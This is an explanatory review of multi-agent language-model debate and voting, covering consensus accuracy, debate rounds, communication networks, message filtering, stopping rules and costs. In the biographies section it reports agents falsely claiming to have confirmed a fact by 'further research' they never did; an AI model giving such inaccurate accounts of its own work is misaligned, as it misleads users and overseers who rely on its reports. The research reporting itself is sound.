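On six of the 198 GPQA problems, Liu's four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in a format the grader didn't recognise. In one of the real errors, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

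Three other papers report the accuracy of unanimous answers from repeated runs of one model. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared three runs of an agent on multi-step tasks. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question to a model eight times.

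| Source | Agents | Test | How often unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | four different models | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 85% | 99.5% |
| Liu | four different models | MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% |
| Liu | four different models | GPQA | 13% | 76.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | eight answers from Qwen3-8B | MedQA, medical exam questions | 59% | 86.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | eight answers from Qwen3-8B | MedXpertQA, expert-level medicine | 29% | 21.0% |
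| *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* | three runs of Llama, Claude or GPT-5 | multi-step tasks | 54–62% | 87–88% |
| *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* | eight answers from GPT-6.1-sol | multiple-choice questions | 80.9% | 78.5% |

Unanimous answers are usually much more accurate than split ones. On MATH-500, Liu's totals imply that the plurality answer was right on about 73% of the problems where the panel split. In a test on computer programs, 95.2% of programs passed when the panel was unanimous, compared with 52.9% when it split. The data in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* show a similar gap for a very small model on MMLU-Pro, with 16 voters that each represented eight sampled answers. The winning answer was right 28% of the time when fewer than 12 voters agreed, and about 67% of the time when 12 or more did.

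Accepting only unanimous results can improve accuracy even where voting barely does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a vote among three runs raised accuracy by no more than two points. Requiring unanimity raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly four in ten tasks unanswered.

How far a unanimous answer can be trusted still depends heavily on the questions. Almost every unanimous answer was right on MATH-500, while 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA. Across the six newer language models in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, 17.8% to 21.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. A designer therefore has to measure the error rate on questions of the intended kind whose answers are known. Liu estimates that a few hundred such questions are enough to predict how a panel will behave.

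## Running the debate rounds

When the first answers don't satisfy the rule, the agents can debate. The usual procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). Each agent first answers alone. The program then sends each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. After a fixed number of these rounds, the most frequent answer becomes the final answer.

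```
for each agent i:
    answer[i] = reply of agent i to the question

repeat for each debate round:
    previous = copy of answer
    for each agent i:
        others = every entry of previous except previous[i]
        answer[i] = reply of agent i to:
                    its own transcript so far
                    + others
                    + "give an updated answer"

return the most frequent entry of answer
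```

The program may call the agents one after another, but the order doesn't matter because each agent reads only the answers from the step before, which are saved in the copy called "previous". The last line applies a plurality rule, which a designer who wants an absolute majority or unanimity would replace with a different test.

### The treasure-chest problem

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents and a word problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, or 595 gems in all.

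| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 225 | 595 |
| First debate round | 560 | 595 |
| Second debate round | 595 | 595 |

Agent 1 initially treated the number of rubies as unknown and guessed 40, and it wrongly subtracted 35 when working out the emeralds. After reading agent 2's solution, it accepted that there were 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 245 emeralds and a total of 560. It corrected the emerald error only in the next round.

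If the debate had stopped one round earlier, the vote would have been a tie between 560 and 595. The code that Du and colleagues released breaks ties by choosing the earliest answer in the list, so it would have returned 560.

Debate can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first, which a plain vote can't do. Three agents asked to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's working, all three gave the right answer, 160.

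### What "two rounds" means

Du and colleagues call the opening answers "Round 1", so their treasure-chest debate has three rounds, although the agents read each other's answers only twice. Their main experiments used three agents and two rounds, so each agent answered alone and then revised its answer once. The released code confirms this, since its loop runs twice and the agents see each other's answers only on the second pass.

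Papers count rounds differently. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the opening answers as round 1, so its round 3 is the second debate round. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts only debate rounds, so zero rounds means a plain vote.

### The original results

Du and colleagues tested the procedure on six tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Three tasks tested reasoning: evaluating arithmetic expressions, solving GSM8K word problems and choosing a good chess move. The other three tested factual accuracy: writing biographies of computer scientists, answering MMLU questions and naming a legal chess move. They compared debate with a single agent, a single agent that checked its own answer once, and a plain vote. The vote used six agents to match the six model calls in a three-agent debate.

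| Task | Sample | One agent | Self-check | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, % | 100 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K, % | 100 | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move quality, engine score | 300 | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies, % | 524 people | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
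| MMLU, % | 100 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Chess move validity, % | 100 | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but most of its leads over the vote are small for samples of this size. The released code computes the margins as standard errors. On GSM8K and MMLU, debate led by about four percentage points, while the standard error of the difference is about five points on GSM8K and nearly seven on MMLU. Chess move validity is the only task where the lead, 9.2 points, is more than twice its standard error. These estimates treat the two scores as independent, but both methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise.

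Debate's advantage over voting is more convincing because it recurred across several tests. On three separate samples from GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four, five and eight points. With GPT-4, debate scored 88% to the vote's 84% on MMLU, and 56% to 45% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Ten agents debating for one round, which takes 20 calls, also beat a vote among 50 agents by four points on each of arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. Later tests, including the one by Choi and colleagues, have often been less favourable to debate.

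The first version of the paper (2023) made debate look stronger than the final version. It reported 69.0% for majority voting on arithmetic, which put debate ahead by 12.8 points instead of 6.8, and it had no majority-vote results for the factual tasks. The 2024 version added these results for MMLU and chess move validity, but not for biographies, because Du and colleagues had no way to take a majority over whole texts.

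The released scoring script for GSM8K mistakenly marks a problem as correct if the winning entry is blank because the script found no number in the agents' answers. This probably happened rarely, because the script accepts the last number anywhere in a response when it can't find one in the required format.

### Why doubtful facts dropped out of the biographies

When a model is unsure of a fact, its copies tend to give different versions of it. Du and colleagues found that agents that read conflicting dates or institutions often left the detail out or settled on one version. When every copy gave the same answer, it was very hard to persuade an agent to change it. When asked directly, the agents expressed high confidence in everything, so disagreement between copies was a better sign of uncertainty than their stated confidence.

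The scoring method can reward this kind of omission. A model judged whether each biography was consistent with each item on a list of known facts. The released script ignores any fact that the judge marks "uncertain", so deleting a wrong date may remove a contradiction that lowered the agent's score. The rise from 66.0% to 73.8% may thus partly reflect biographies that make fewer specific claims. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 93 correct. In six of the seven errors, the judge had marked a fact inconsistent when the biography only left part of it out, so omission didn't always help.

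Debate also spread some errors. In one debate, an agent falsely credited the computer scientist David S. Johnson with the 2013 Turing Award, while another mentioned the Knuth Prize, which he did win. After a debate round, the first agent's biography listed both. In another debate, one agent said that the roboticist Tomas Lozano-Perez came from Spain and the other said Cuba. Both then correctly answered Cuba and claimed to have confirmed it by "further research", although neither had done any.

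Agents also agreed on wrong answers and, according to the 2023 version, affirmed them confidently. After debating MMLU questions, agents using a small Llama chat model reached 100% agreement but 47.7% accuracy, so they agreed on a wrong answer to more than half the questions. On arithmetic with gpt-3.5-turbo, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own wording fell from 0.280 in round 1 to 0.203 in round 4. Du and colleagues took this as growing confidence, which can also accompany wrong answers.

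### How common each design is

Du and colleagues made several choices in their procedure that another designer could make differently. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) classifies 151 debate designs from 141 papers. Some papers tried more than one option, so the shares of the options for each choice can total more than 100%.

| Choice | Most common | Alternatives |
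|---|---|---|
| Who reads whom | everyone reads everyone, 72.2% | a restricted network, 23.2%; separate groups, 3.3% |
| Timing | all at once, 47.0% | in turn, 42.4%; a mixture, 8.0% |
| Form of the messages | full text, 86.1% | summaries, 10.6% |
| Models | copies of one model, 81.5% | different models, 27.8% |

Motger and colleagues conclude that the common options became standard by convention, with few direct comparisons behind them.

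### Answering at once or in turn

When agents answer in turn, each can build on the latest contribution instead of waiting for the next round. But if they also take turns in the opening step, only the first agent answers independently. Each later agent has read all the earlier answers, so an early mistake can influence everyone who follows. Kaesberg and colleagues counter this by having every agent write a draft before reading anyone else's.

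In their survey, Motger and colleagues found that researchers rarely test the effect of speaking order, even though many of their systems depend on it. Randomizing the order in each round at least prevents the same agent from always setting the direction. The survey also cites two studies in which having agents answer simultaneously made them less dependent on one another and preserved more variety.

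Simultaneous debate is also faster. Five agents that each give an initial answer and then debate for two rounds make 15 calls in total. These calls run in three parallel batches if the agents answer at the same time, but one after another if they take turns.

### Who reads whom

When every agent reads every other agent's responses, good and bad arguments both spread quickly. The prompts also fill with repetition as the group grows. A common alternative is a ring in which each agent reads only its two neighbours. In a ring of eight, an argument can take four debate rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side.

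Wang and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate network would do better. They ran eight copies of GPT-4o-mini for 14 rounds, including the opening answers, and in each debate round every copy read the answers of two others. The researchers averaged accuracy over five benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of school-level science questions.

| How the program picks the two agents | Average accuracy |
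|---|---|
| Same two neighbours every round | 76.3% |
| One fixed neighbour and one random agent | 77.1% |
| Two random agents, redrawn every round | 76.9% |
| Pattern depends on how much the agents disagree | 76.5% |
| Links learned from practice questions | 76.3% |

All five results are within a point of one another, while scores on individual benchmarks often varied by one to five points between runs. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend random selection as the baseline for more complex schemes. They did not test a version in which each of the eight agents read all the others, so the experiment doesn't show how limiting each agent to two others affected the results.

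Random selection can leave an answer unread. Each of the other seven agents has a 2/7 chance of drawing a given agent's answer, so the chance that none of them reads it in a particular round is (5/7)⁷, about 9%. If that agent is the only one with the right answer, the others can't see it until the next round at the earliest.

### Reasoning, bare answers and summaries

Agents gain much more from one another's reasoning than from the answers alone. Du and colleagues compared the two, and their results are close to those of the plain vote.

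| | Vote | Debate with bare answers | Debate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.0% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 67.0% | 63.0% | 71.1% |

When agents saw only each other's answers, without the reasoning, debate did slightly better than the vote on two tasks and worse on the third. An agent that sees only another agent's answer, such as "595", has no way to check it. In the treasure-chest debate, agent 1 could correct the number of rubies because agent 2 had written out the subtraction.

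When many agents share their full reasoning, prompts become long. A model can first condense the other agents' responses into one text, and in Du and colleagues' tests this did not lower accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 87.0% with summaries and 85.0% without, and on MMLU it was 73.0% with and 71.1% without. These differences of about two percentage points are too small to show that summaries help. A summary may also leave out a step that another agent needed to see, and average accuracy could hide this.

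Motger and colleagues describe CIPHER, in which agents exchange lists of numbers that represent mixtures of likely words, instead of text. It performed 0.5 to 5.0% better than debate in ordinary language. However, people can't read these messages, so they can't follow how the agents reached their answer.

### Choosing which messages to pass on

A program can also shorten the prompts by leaving out whole responses. The question is then which ones to keep. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a message from someone who disagrees is worth more than another copy of the majority's reasoning. They support this with a formula for the number of independent responses that N correlated ones are worth:

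N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between responses. Liu's measurements put the correlation between errors in repeated answers from one model at 0.68. At that value, four agents are worth about 1.3 independent ones and eight are worth about 1.4. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for votes or debates.

Their method works in three steps before each debate round:

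- The program attaches an uncertainty score to each response, based on the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- It tells the agents which answer won the previous vote.
- A separate model picks the responses that differ most from the winner and from one another, and the program passes these on unchanged. If the model picks none, the agents see everything.

Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. The two that chose A receive only the argument for B. The agent that chose B would learn nothing new from seeing only its own answer, so it receives all three.

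Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models on six tasks, including arithmetic, GSM8K, logic and medical questions. Four copies of the same model took part in each debate. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Model | Vote | Debate with all messages | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
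| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Selecting messages beat both alternatives for every model, but the comparison is biased toward debate. Nguyen and colleagues ran two debate rounds and reported whichever scored better, which a deployed system couldn't do without an answer key. The vote had only one result to report. The scores are also noisy. A plain vote involves no messages, so changing which agents read each other's messages shouldn't affect it. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's vote on GSM8K scored 49.4% in the experiments where every agent read all the others and 60.4% in those with fewer links. That 11-point gap is larger than any of the average gains in the table.

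It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from disagreement. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, a plain vote scored 73.0% and ordinary debate only 46.3%. Keeping the most divergent responses raised debate to 79.7%, but keeping the most similar ones also raised it to 73.0%. Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from recovering the accuracy lost in ordinary debate, which either filter could do. Having the filtering model list the numbers of the responses to keep, rather than write out the messages itself, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's arithmetic score from 57.0% to 74.7%.

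Other recent designs use different signals to choose messages or links. *SVR-MAD* (2026) starts with a few trial exchanges and favours agents that keep their answer after reading another agent's. An agent may keep its answer because the answer is right or because the agent rarely changes its answers, so the signal is informative only if agents keep right answers more often than wrong ones. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) combines past reliability, current confidence, disagreement, relevance and cost to pick a small number of links. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) removes evidence that the recipient already has and delivers each sentence of evidence once, however many agents repeat it. This approach suits tasks in which agents start with different documents,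 because copies of a model answering the same short question have little private evidence to exchange.

### Prompts that make agents yield or hold out

A small change in prompt wording affects how readily agents adopt each other's answers. In one prompt, Du and colleagues ask each agent for an update "based off the opinion of other agents". In the other, they tell the agent to use those opinions "as additional advice", which leaves more weight on its own answer. After two debate rounds on GSM8K, agreement among gpt-3.5-turbo agents was 96.1% with the first prompt and 92.3% with the second. For GPT-4 agents, the figures were 99.7% and 97.0%.

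The prompt that encouraged agents to hold out made debates longer but led to more accurate final answers. A likely reason is that one agent's right answer stays in the debate long enough for the others to examine it. Holding out has a drawback under a unanimity rule, since every additional round requires more calls and the agents may still disagree at the end.

Training on human preferences also makes agents more willing to agree. Du and colleagues compared a base Llama model with a chat version trained this way. On GSM8K, agreement after debate was 51.3% for the base model and 62.7% for the chat model. On MMLU, it was 74.3% and 100%. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore make another yield too easily.

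Assigning agents opposite sides is a stronger way to maintain disagreement. In a design by Liang and colleagues, one agent defends an answer, another attacks it and a moderator decides. Du and colleagues tested this design on their own tasks, and it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU. A single agent did better on all three. Du and colleagues developed a rival method, but their results suggest that an agent required to attack a correct answer can mislead the group.

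### Personas and mixed models

Different personas may lead copies of the same model to approach a question differently. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, a difference of about three questions. Motger and colleagues found distinct personas in 53.6% of designs, but found few tests that isolate their effect. They also cite research in which personas alone didn't produce different reasoning, so the researchers also had to assign different solution methods.

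Agents in a debate can run on different models as well as follow different instructions. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17 through debate. One problem asked how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if, 40% of the way through, a 20-minute restart forces the download to begin again. Bard answered 100 minutes and ChatGPT answered 120. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT found the right answer, 160.

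Twenty problems are too few to measure the benefit of mixing models, and the experiment didn't include a debate between two copies of ChatGPT. Tillmann points out that models of very different ability may not suit each other as debaters. If agents tend to yield, a weak model can lead a strong one to adopt its mistakes. Motger and colleagues add that when a mixed group beats a uniform one, it is hard to tell whether the debate helped or the mixed group contained a better model.

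### How many rounds to run

The early rounds bring most of the benefit. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic test with three agents, accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth, that is, through the initial answers and three rounds of debate. Further rounds brought little change, according to the 2023 version of the paper. The agents also struggled to process longer debates in full.

Wang and colleagues tested much longer debates. When each agent read the responses of two randomly chosen agents in each round, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.3% after two rounds and 76.9% after 13. Two rounds used 12,400 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of one), and 13 rounds used 57,400.

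Newer models mostly showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58.7% on GPQA-Diamond after two debate rounds and 54.7% after 13, and its results on GSM8K and the science test ARC-Challenge were also slightly better after two rounds. GPT-4.1 was an exception on GSM8K, where its score rose from 91.3% to 96.0% in the longer debate. One or two rounds are a sensible starting point, but a longer debate is worth testing on the intended model and task before ruling it out.

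### The cost in calls and text

Let n be the number of agents, D the number of debate rounds and L the average length of an answer. Each agent answers once at the start and once per debate round, so the number of model calls is

n(D + 1).

The total text that the agents write is this number times L. The text they read grows faster. If each prompt contains the agent's own last answer and those of the n − 1 others, each agent reads n answers per debate round, and the group reads

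n²DL

in addition to the question and instructions. Doubling the number of agents doubles the calls but quadruples the reading.

The released code sends each agent its entire transcript every time. By debate round d, the transcript contains d earlier answers from each of the n agents. Adding this up over all the rounds and agents gives

n²L × D(D + 1)/2.

| Agents | Debate rounds | Calls | Answers read, latest only | Answers read, full transcript |
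|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 54 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 300 | 600 |

As these formulas show, Du and colleagues' comparison of debate with the vote leaves out the text that the agents read and counts only what they wrote. Both methods used six calls, and on GSM8K the agents wrote fewer tokens per problem when debating (524) than when voting (660). But an opening answer on GSM8K averaged about 110 tokens, so three debating agents that each read three of them read roughly 1,000 tokens of answers in total, while the six voters read only the question.

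If each agent reads only k others and its own last answer, n² in the formulas becomes n(k + 1), and the number of answers read no longer grows quadratically with the number of agents. Eight agents that each read two others, for example, read 24 answers per debate round instead of 64. Sending only the latest answers removes the quadratic growth with the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues' agents worked this way, and going from three answer rounds to 14 multiplied their token use by about 4.6, almost exactly the same factor as the increase in model calls.

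Selecting which messages to keep takes a model call, which reduces the savings from discarding the rest. Nguyen and colleagues' filter cut the number of messages by up to 32%, but the debates took 3 to 14% longer.

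## When to stop, and what to do without agreement

The voting threshold can also decide when a debate ends. After each round, the program counts the answers. If one meets the threshold, the program returns it. Otherwise, the agents debate again. A limit on the number of rounds stops a deadlocked group from debating forever, and Tillmann found such a limit in almost every paper reviewed. A system also needs a fallback for debates that reach the limit without a decision.

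### A five-agent example

Suppose five agents vote 2-2-1, then 3-2, then 5-0. The program extracts the votes from their written answers, so counting them takes no extra model calls.

| Step | Votes for A, B and C | Calls so far | Plurality | Absolute majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 2-2-1 | 5 | tie, continue | continue | continue |
| First debate round | 3-2-0 | 10 | stop with A | stop with A | continue |
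| Second debate round | 5-0-0 | 15 | | | stop with A |

Unanimity took five more calls than the other rules and returned the same answer. The extra round would have changed the answer if the two agents that answered B had persuaded the other three. If the first split had been 2-1-1-1, plurality would still have stopped after five calls.

Checking for agreement before the first debate round can save many model calls. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models answer MMLU-Pro questions and then debate for three rounds, which takes 12 calls per question. The models agreed on 53% of the questions before any debate. The results imply that stopping at unanimity would take about five calls per question on average. Some systems, such as Kaesberg's voting protocols, lose this saving because the agents discuss for three rounds before the first vote, even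 if they agreed from the start.

A program that calls its agents one at a time can also stop partway through a vote. Once three of five agents agree, the other two can't change the majority. If the agents are independent and each is right 70% of the time on a two-option question, stopping then cuts the average number of calls from 5 to 3.9.

### Other ways to end a debate

Many systems run a fixed number of rounds, which makes the amount of compute predictable. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) says this rule is popular because it is the easiest to program. Agents often agree on easy questions in the first round, but may still disagree on hard ones after five rounds.

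The paper instead proposes having a judging model score the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. A statistical test combines the scores and ends the debate once the evidence is strong enough. The designer chooses how often the test may err in each direction, but those error rates are guaranteed only under the test's standard assumptions, which include independent observations. Debate rounds are not independent, because each builds on the one before.

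Stopping at the first agreement may mean accepting a temporary lead, since a 3-2 majority can reverse in the next round. A more cautious rule requires the same winner in two successive rounds. In the example above, absolute majority would then need 15 calls instead of 10.

A program can also stop the debate when no agent changes its answer, which detects deadlock as well as agreement. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents debate, and the program ends the exchange if one keeps answering A and the other B. It also stops if they keep swapping answers, which a check for unchanged answers would miss. In either case the debate ends without a winner, and the system needs another way to choose.

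### Two designs from 2023

*Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined a stopping rule for each model with one for the group. A model stops sending and receiving messages once it repeats its answer from the previous round. The discussion ends when a majority of the models agree. According to Tillmann, most cases reached consensus within three rounds.

The exit rule saves calls, but it can remove a model that has been right from the start. If that model repeats its answer after the first exchange, it leaves the debate and can't argue for that answer in later rounds.

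Yin and colleagues also estimated each model's confidence from changes in its answers. A model's score is the share of rounds in which it gave its most common answer. A model that gives three different answers in three rounds scores 1/3, and one that gives the same answer every time scores 1. Other models can use the score to judge how much to trust its messages, although a model that keeps repeating a mistake also scores 1.

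Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, paired the confidence-weighted vote described earlier with a round limit, so a discussion could end without unanimity. Their agents were ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, and a question took three, six or nine calls depending on the length of the discussion. If pᵢ is agent i's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the system returned the answer a with the highest value of

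W(a) = the sum of f(pᵢ) over all agents i that answered a.

The function f adjusts the stated confidence because language models tend to be overconfident. Suppose two agents answer A with adjusted confidences of 0.3 each, and the third answers B with 0.8. A plurality vote picks A, but the weighted vote picks B by 0.8 to 0.6.

If all three agents agree, the weights can't change the winner, so the weighted vote affects the final answer only when the discussion reaches its limit without agreement. Chen and colleagues found that an unweighted vote also worked well and that the adjusted weights were only slightly better.

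### Testing five stopping methods

In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested early stopping on debates they had already run for ten rounds. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini predicted how many stars, from one to five, a person had given a film. One agent had basic details of the person and the film, another had the person's ratings of other films, and the third had other people's ratings of this film. In every round, each agent sent a message, made a proposal and voted, so a full run took about 90 model calls.

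The researchers compared five ways of stopping earlier:

- First agreement: stop as soon as a proposal passes the vote.
- Consecutive agreements: stop if a proposal has passed and no agent makes a new one in the next round.
- Validation checkpoint: stop at a fixed round, chosen because the best results came around then in practice runs.
- Information distance: stop when the messages become very similar to those of the previous round, as measured by embeddings.
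- Dialogue act: stop when certain sequences of message types appear, such as a request followed by a proposal. The program learns from practice runs which sequences go with good results.

They also calculated the result of an "oracle" that uses the true rating to pick the best round of each run. The table shows the average error in stars over 100 predictions. Besides the three rules compared so far, it includes rated voting, where agents score each proposal; ranked voting, where they put the proposals in order; and cumulative voting, where they divide a fixed number of points among the proposals.

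| Voting rule | All ten rounds | First agreement | Consecutive agreements | Validation checkpoint | Information distance | Dialogue act | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Absolute majority | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Plurality | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Rated | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
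| Ranked | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Cumulative | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Debates that stopped at the first agreement lasted 1.2 rounds on average. Their error, averaged over the six voting rules, was 0.83, the same as after ten rounds. Stopping early gave lower error than the full debate under unanimity, majority and plurality, but higher error under the three rules that collect scores, rankings or points.

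Cho and colleagues prefer the two methods that use the content of the messages, but on this task the simpler consecutive-agreement rule did at least as well, with an average error of 0.81. The dialogue-act method stopped only about a third of its debates early, so most ran the full ten rounds. Differences of one or two hundredths of a star are too small to rank the methods on 100 predictions.

The oracle, which picks the best of ten rounds with hindsight, had an average error of 0.66. A real stopping rule can't be expected to come close. Predictions vary from round to round, so picking the best one afterward would lower the error even if it made no difference when the agents stopped.

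Long debates add little, perhaps because the messages become longer and more repetitive. Averaged over the film task and a trading game, messages grew 84% longer between the first round and the tenth. In the film task alone, they grew from about 67 words to 105. By the end, messages were about 90% similar to those from the previous round.

### Drawing answers until one leads

A group of fixed size makes as many calls for an easy question as for a hard one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead draws independent answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. The agents don't debate, so the extra calls produce new answers.

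For a question with two possible answers, where each draw is right with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins is

P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

and, unless p is exactly 0.5, the average number of draws is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1). If p is 0.7, this gives the following results.

| Required lead | Right answer wins | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
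| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |

A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. Stopping when one answer leads by two is slightly more accurate and needs fewer calls. A lead of three is as reliable as a unanimous answer from three agents, but requiring unanimity leaves 63% of these questions unanswered, while the lead rule keeps drawing answers until one is three ahead.

The number of draws has no upper limit, and the average is highest when the leading answers are about equally likely. If p is 0.5, reaching a lead of three takes nine draws on average, and either answer is still equally likely to win. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong result more likely.

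Meyerson and colleagues used the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The test therefore measured whether the model could follow instructions without error, not whether it could find the solution.

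If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a run that accepts the first answer at every step has practically no chance of finishing a task of this length without a mistake. Assuming errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

Using GPT-4.1-mini and a required lead of three, the system completed every step correctly. Almost all calls produced the first three answers to each step, though one step took 18 rounds. The errors were not fully independent, since the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. The system reduced this correlation by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.

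### When the rounds run out

The simplest response to a tie is to vote again. If nothing has changed since the last vote, a second ballot is little better than drawing lots, so Kaesberg's agents discuss for another round first. An odd number of agents makes ties less common but doesn't rule them out, since five agents can split 2-2-1. It also makes an absolute majority easier to reach, because five agents need only three matching votes, the same number as four. In the trading game that Cho and colleagues ran under majority rule, groups of three, four and five agents achieved 80%, 65% and 75% of the highest possible score, respectively.

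If the agents still disagree at the limit, the system can lower the threshold. It might require unanimity first, then accept an absolute majority, and finally a plurality. This almost always produces an answer, but a user can't tell a 5-0 result from a 2-1-1-1 result unless the system reports the count. A plurality vote can also tie, so the last step needs a tie-break.

Kaesberg's voting protocols return the first agent's answer if the vote is still tied at the round limit. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it ignores how many votes each answer received. In a 2-2-1 split, it may return the answer that only one agent supports.

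Another option is to have a judging model choose the answer. In the prompts from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a "strict consensus judge" checks whether all the answers mean the same thing. It accepts abbreviations and spelling variants but rejects a different name, date or number. If the agents disagree, a moderator reads their answers from every round and picks the most likely one, with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

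There is some evidence that a judge chooses better than a vote. Tillmann cites a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge outperformed majority voting on debates that ended without consensus. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) compared the two methods on all debates. In both cases, the agents used a small Llama model, and the same trained model decided when to stop. On MATH-500, the judge scored 33.6% and the vote 29.4%. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the judge scored 27.7% and the vote 24.1%. Their scores on the other three tests were within about one point of each other. When the stopping model was also trained to choose the answer, it had the best score on four of the five tests and tied with the judge on AMC.

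Using a judge also makes the result depend on one model, which can overrule a correct majority and is susceptible to the position bias described earlier.

When a group is revising an existing decision, it can keep that decision if it cannot agree on a change. Cho and colleagues used this fallback both when no proposal passed and when several did. It prevents a divided group from making a hasty change, but it also keeps a bad decision in place, and in the first round there may be no decision to keep.

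### Giving no answer, or asking a person

A system can also leave the question unanswered or pass it to a person, which makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay. Wang and colleagues designed a rule that gives the person a shortlist. Each agent assigns a probability to every option, and the program averages the agents' probabilities for each option and keeps the options above a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff using questions with known answers, so that the right option stays on the list about 95% of the time.

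If one option remains, the system returns it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question. The table compares this rule with stopping at unanimity. The accuracy figures cover the questions each rule settled before the last round.

| Subject | Settled by unanimity | Right | Settled by the shortlist rule | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
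| Physics | 95.1% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
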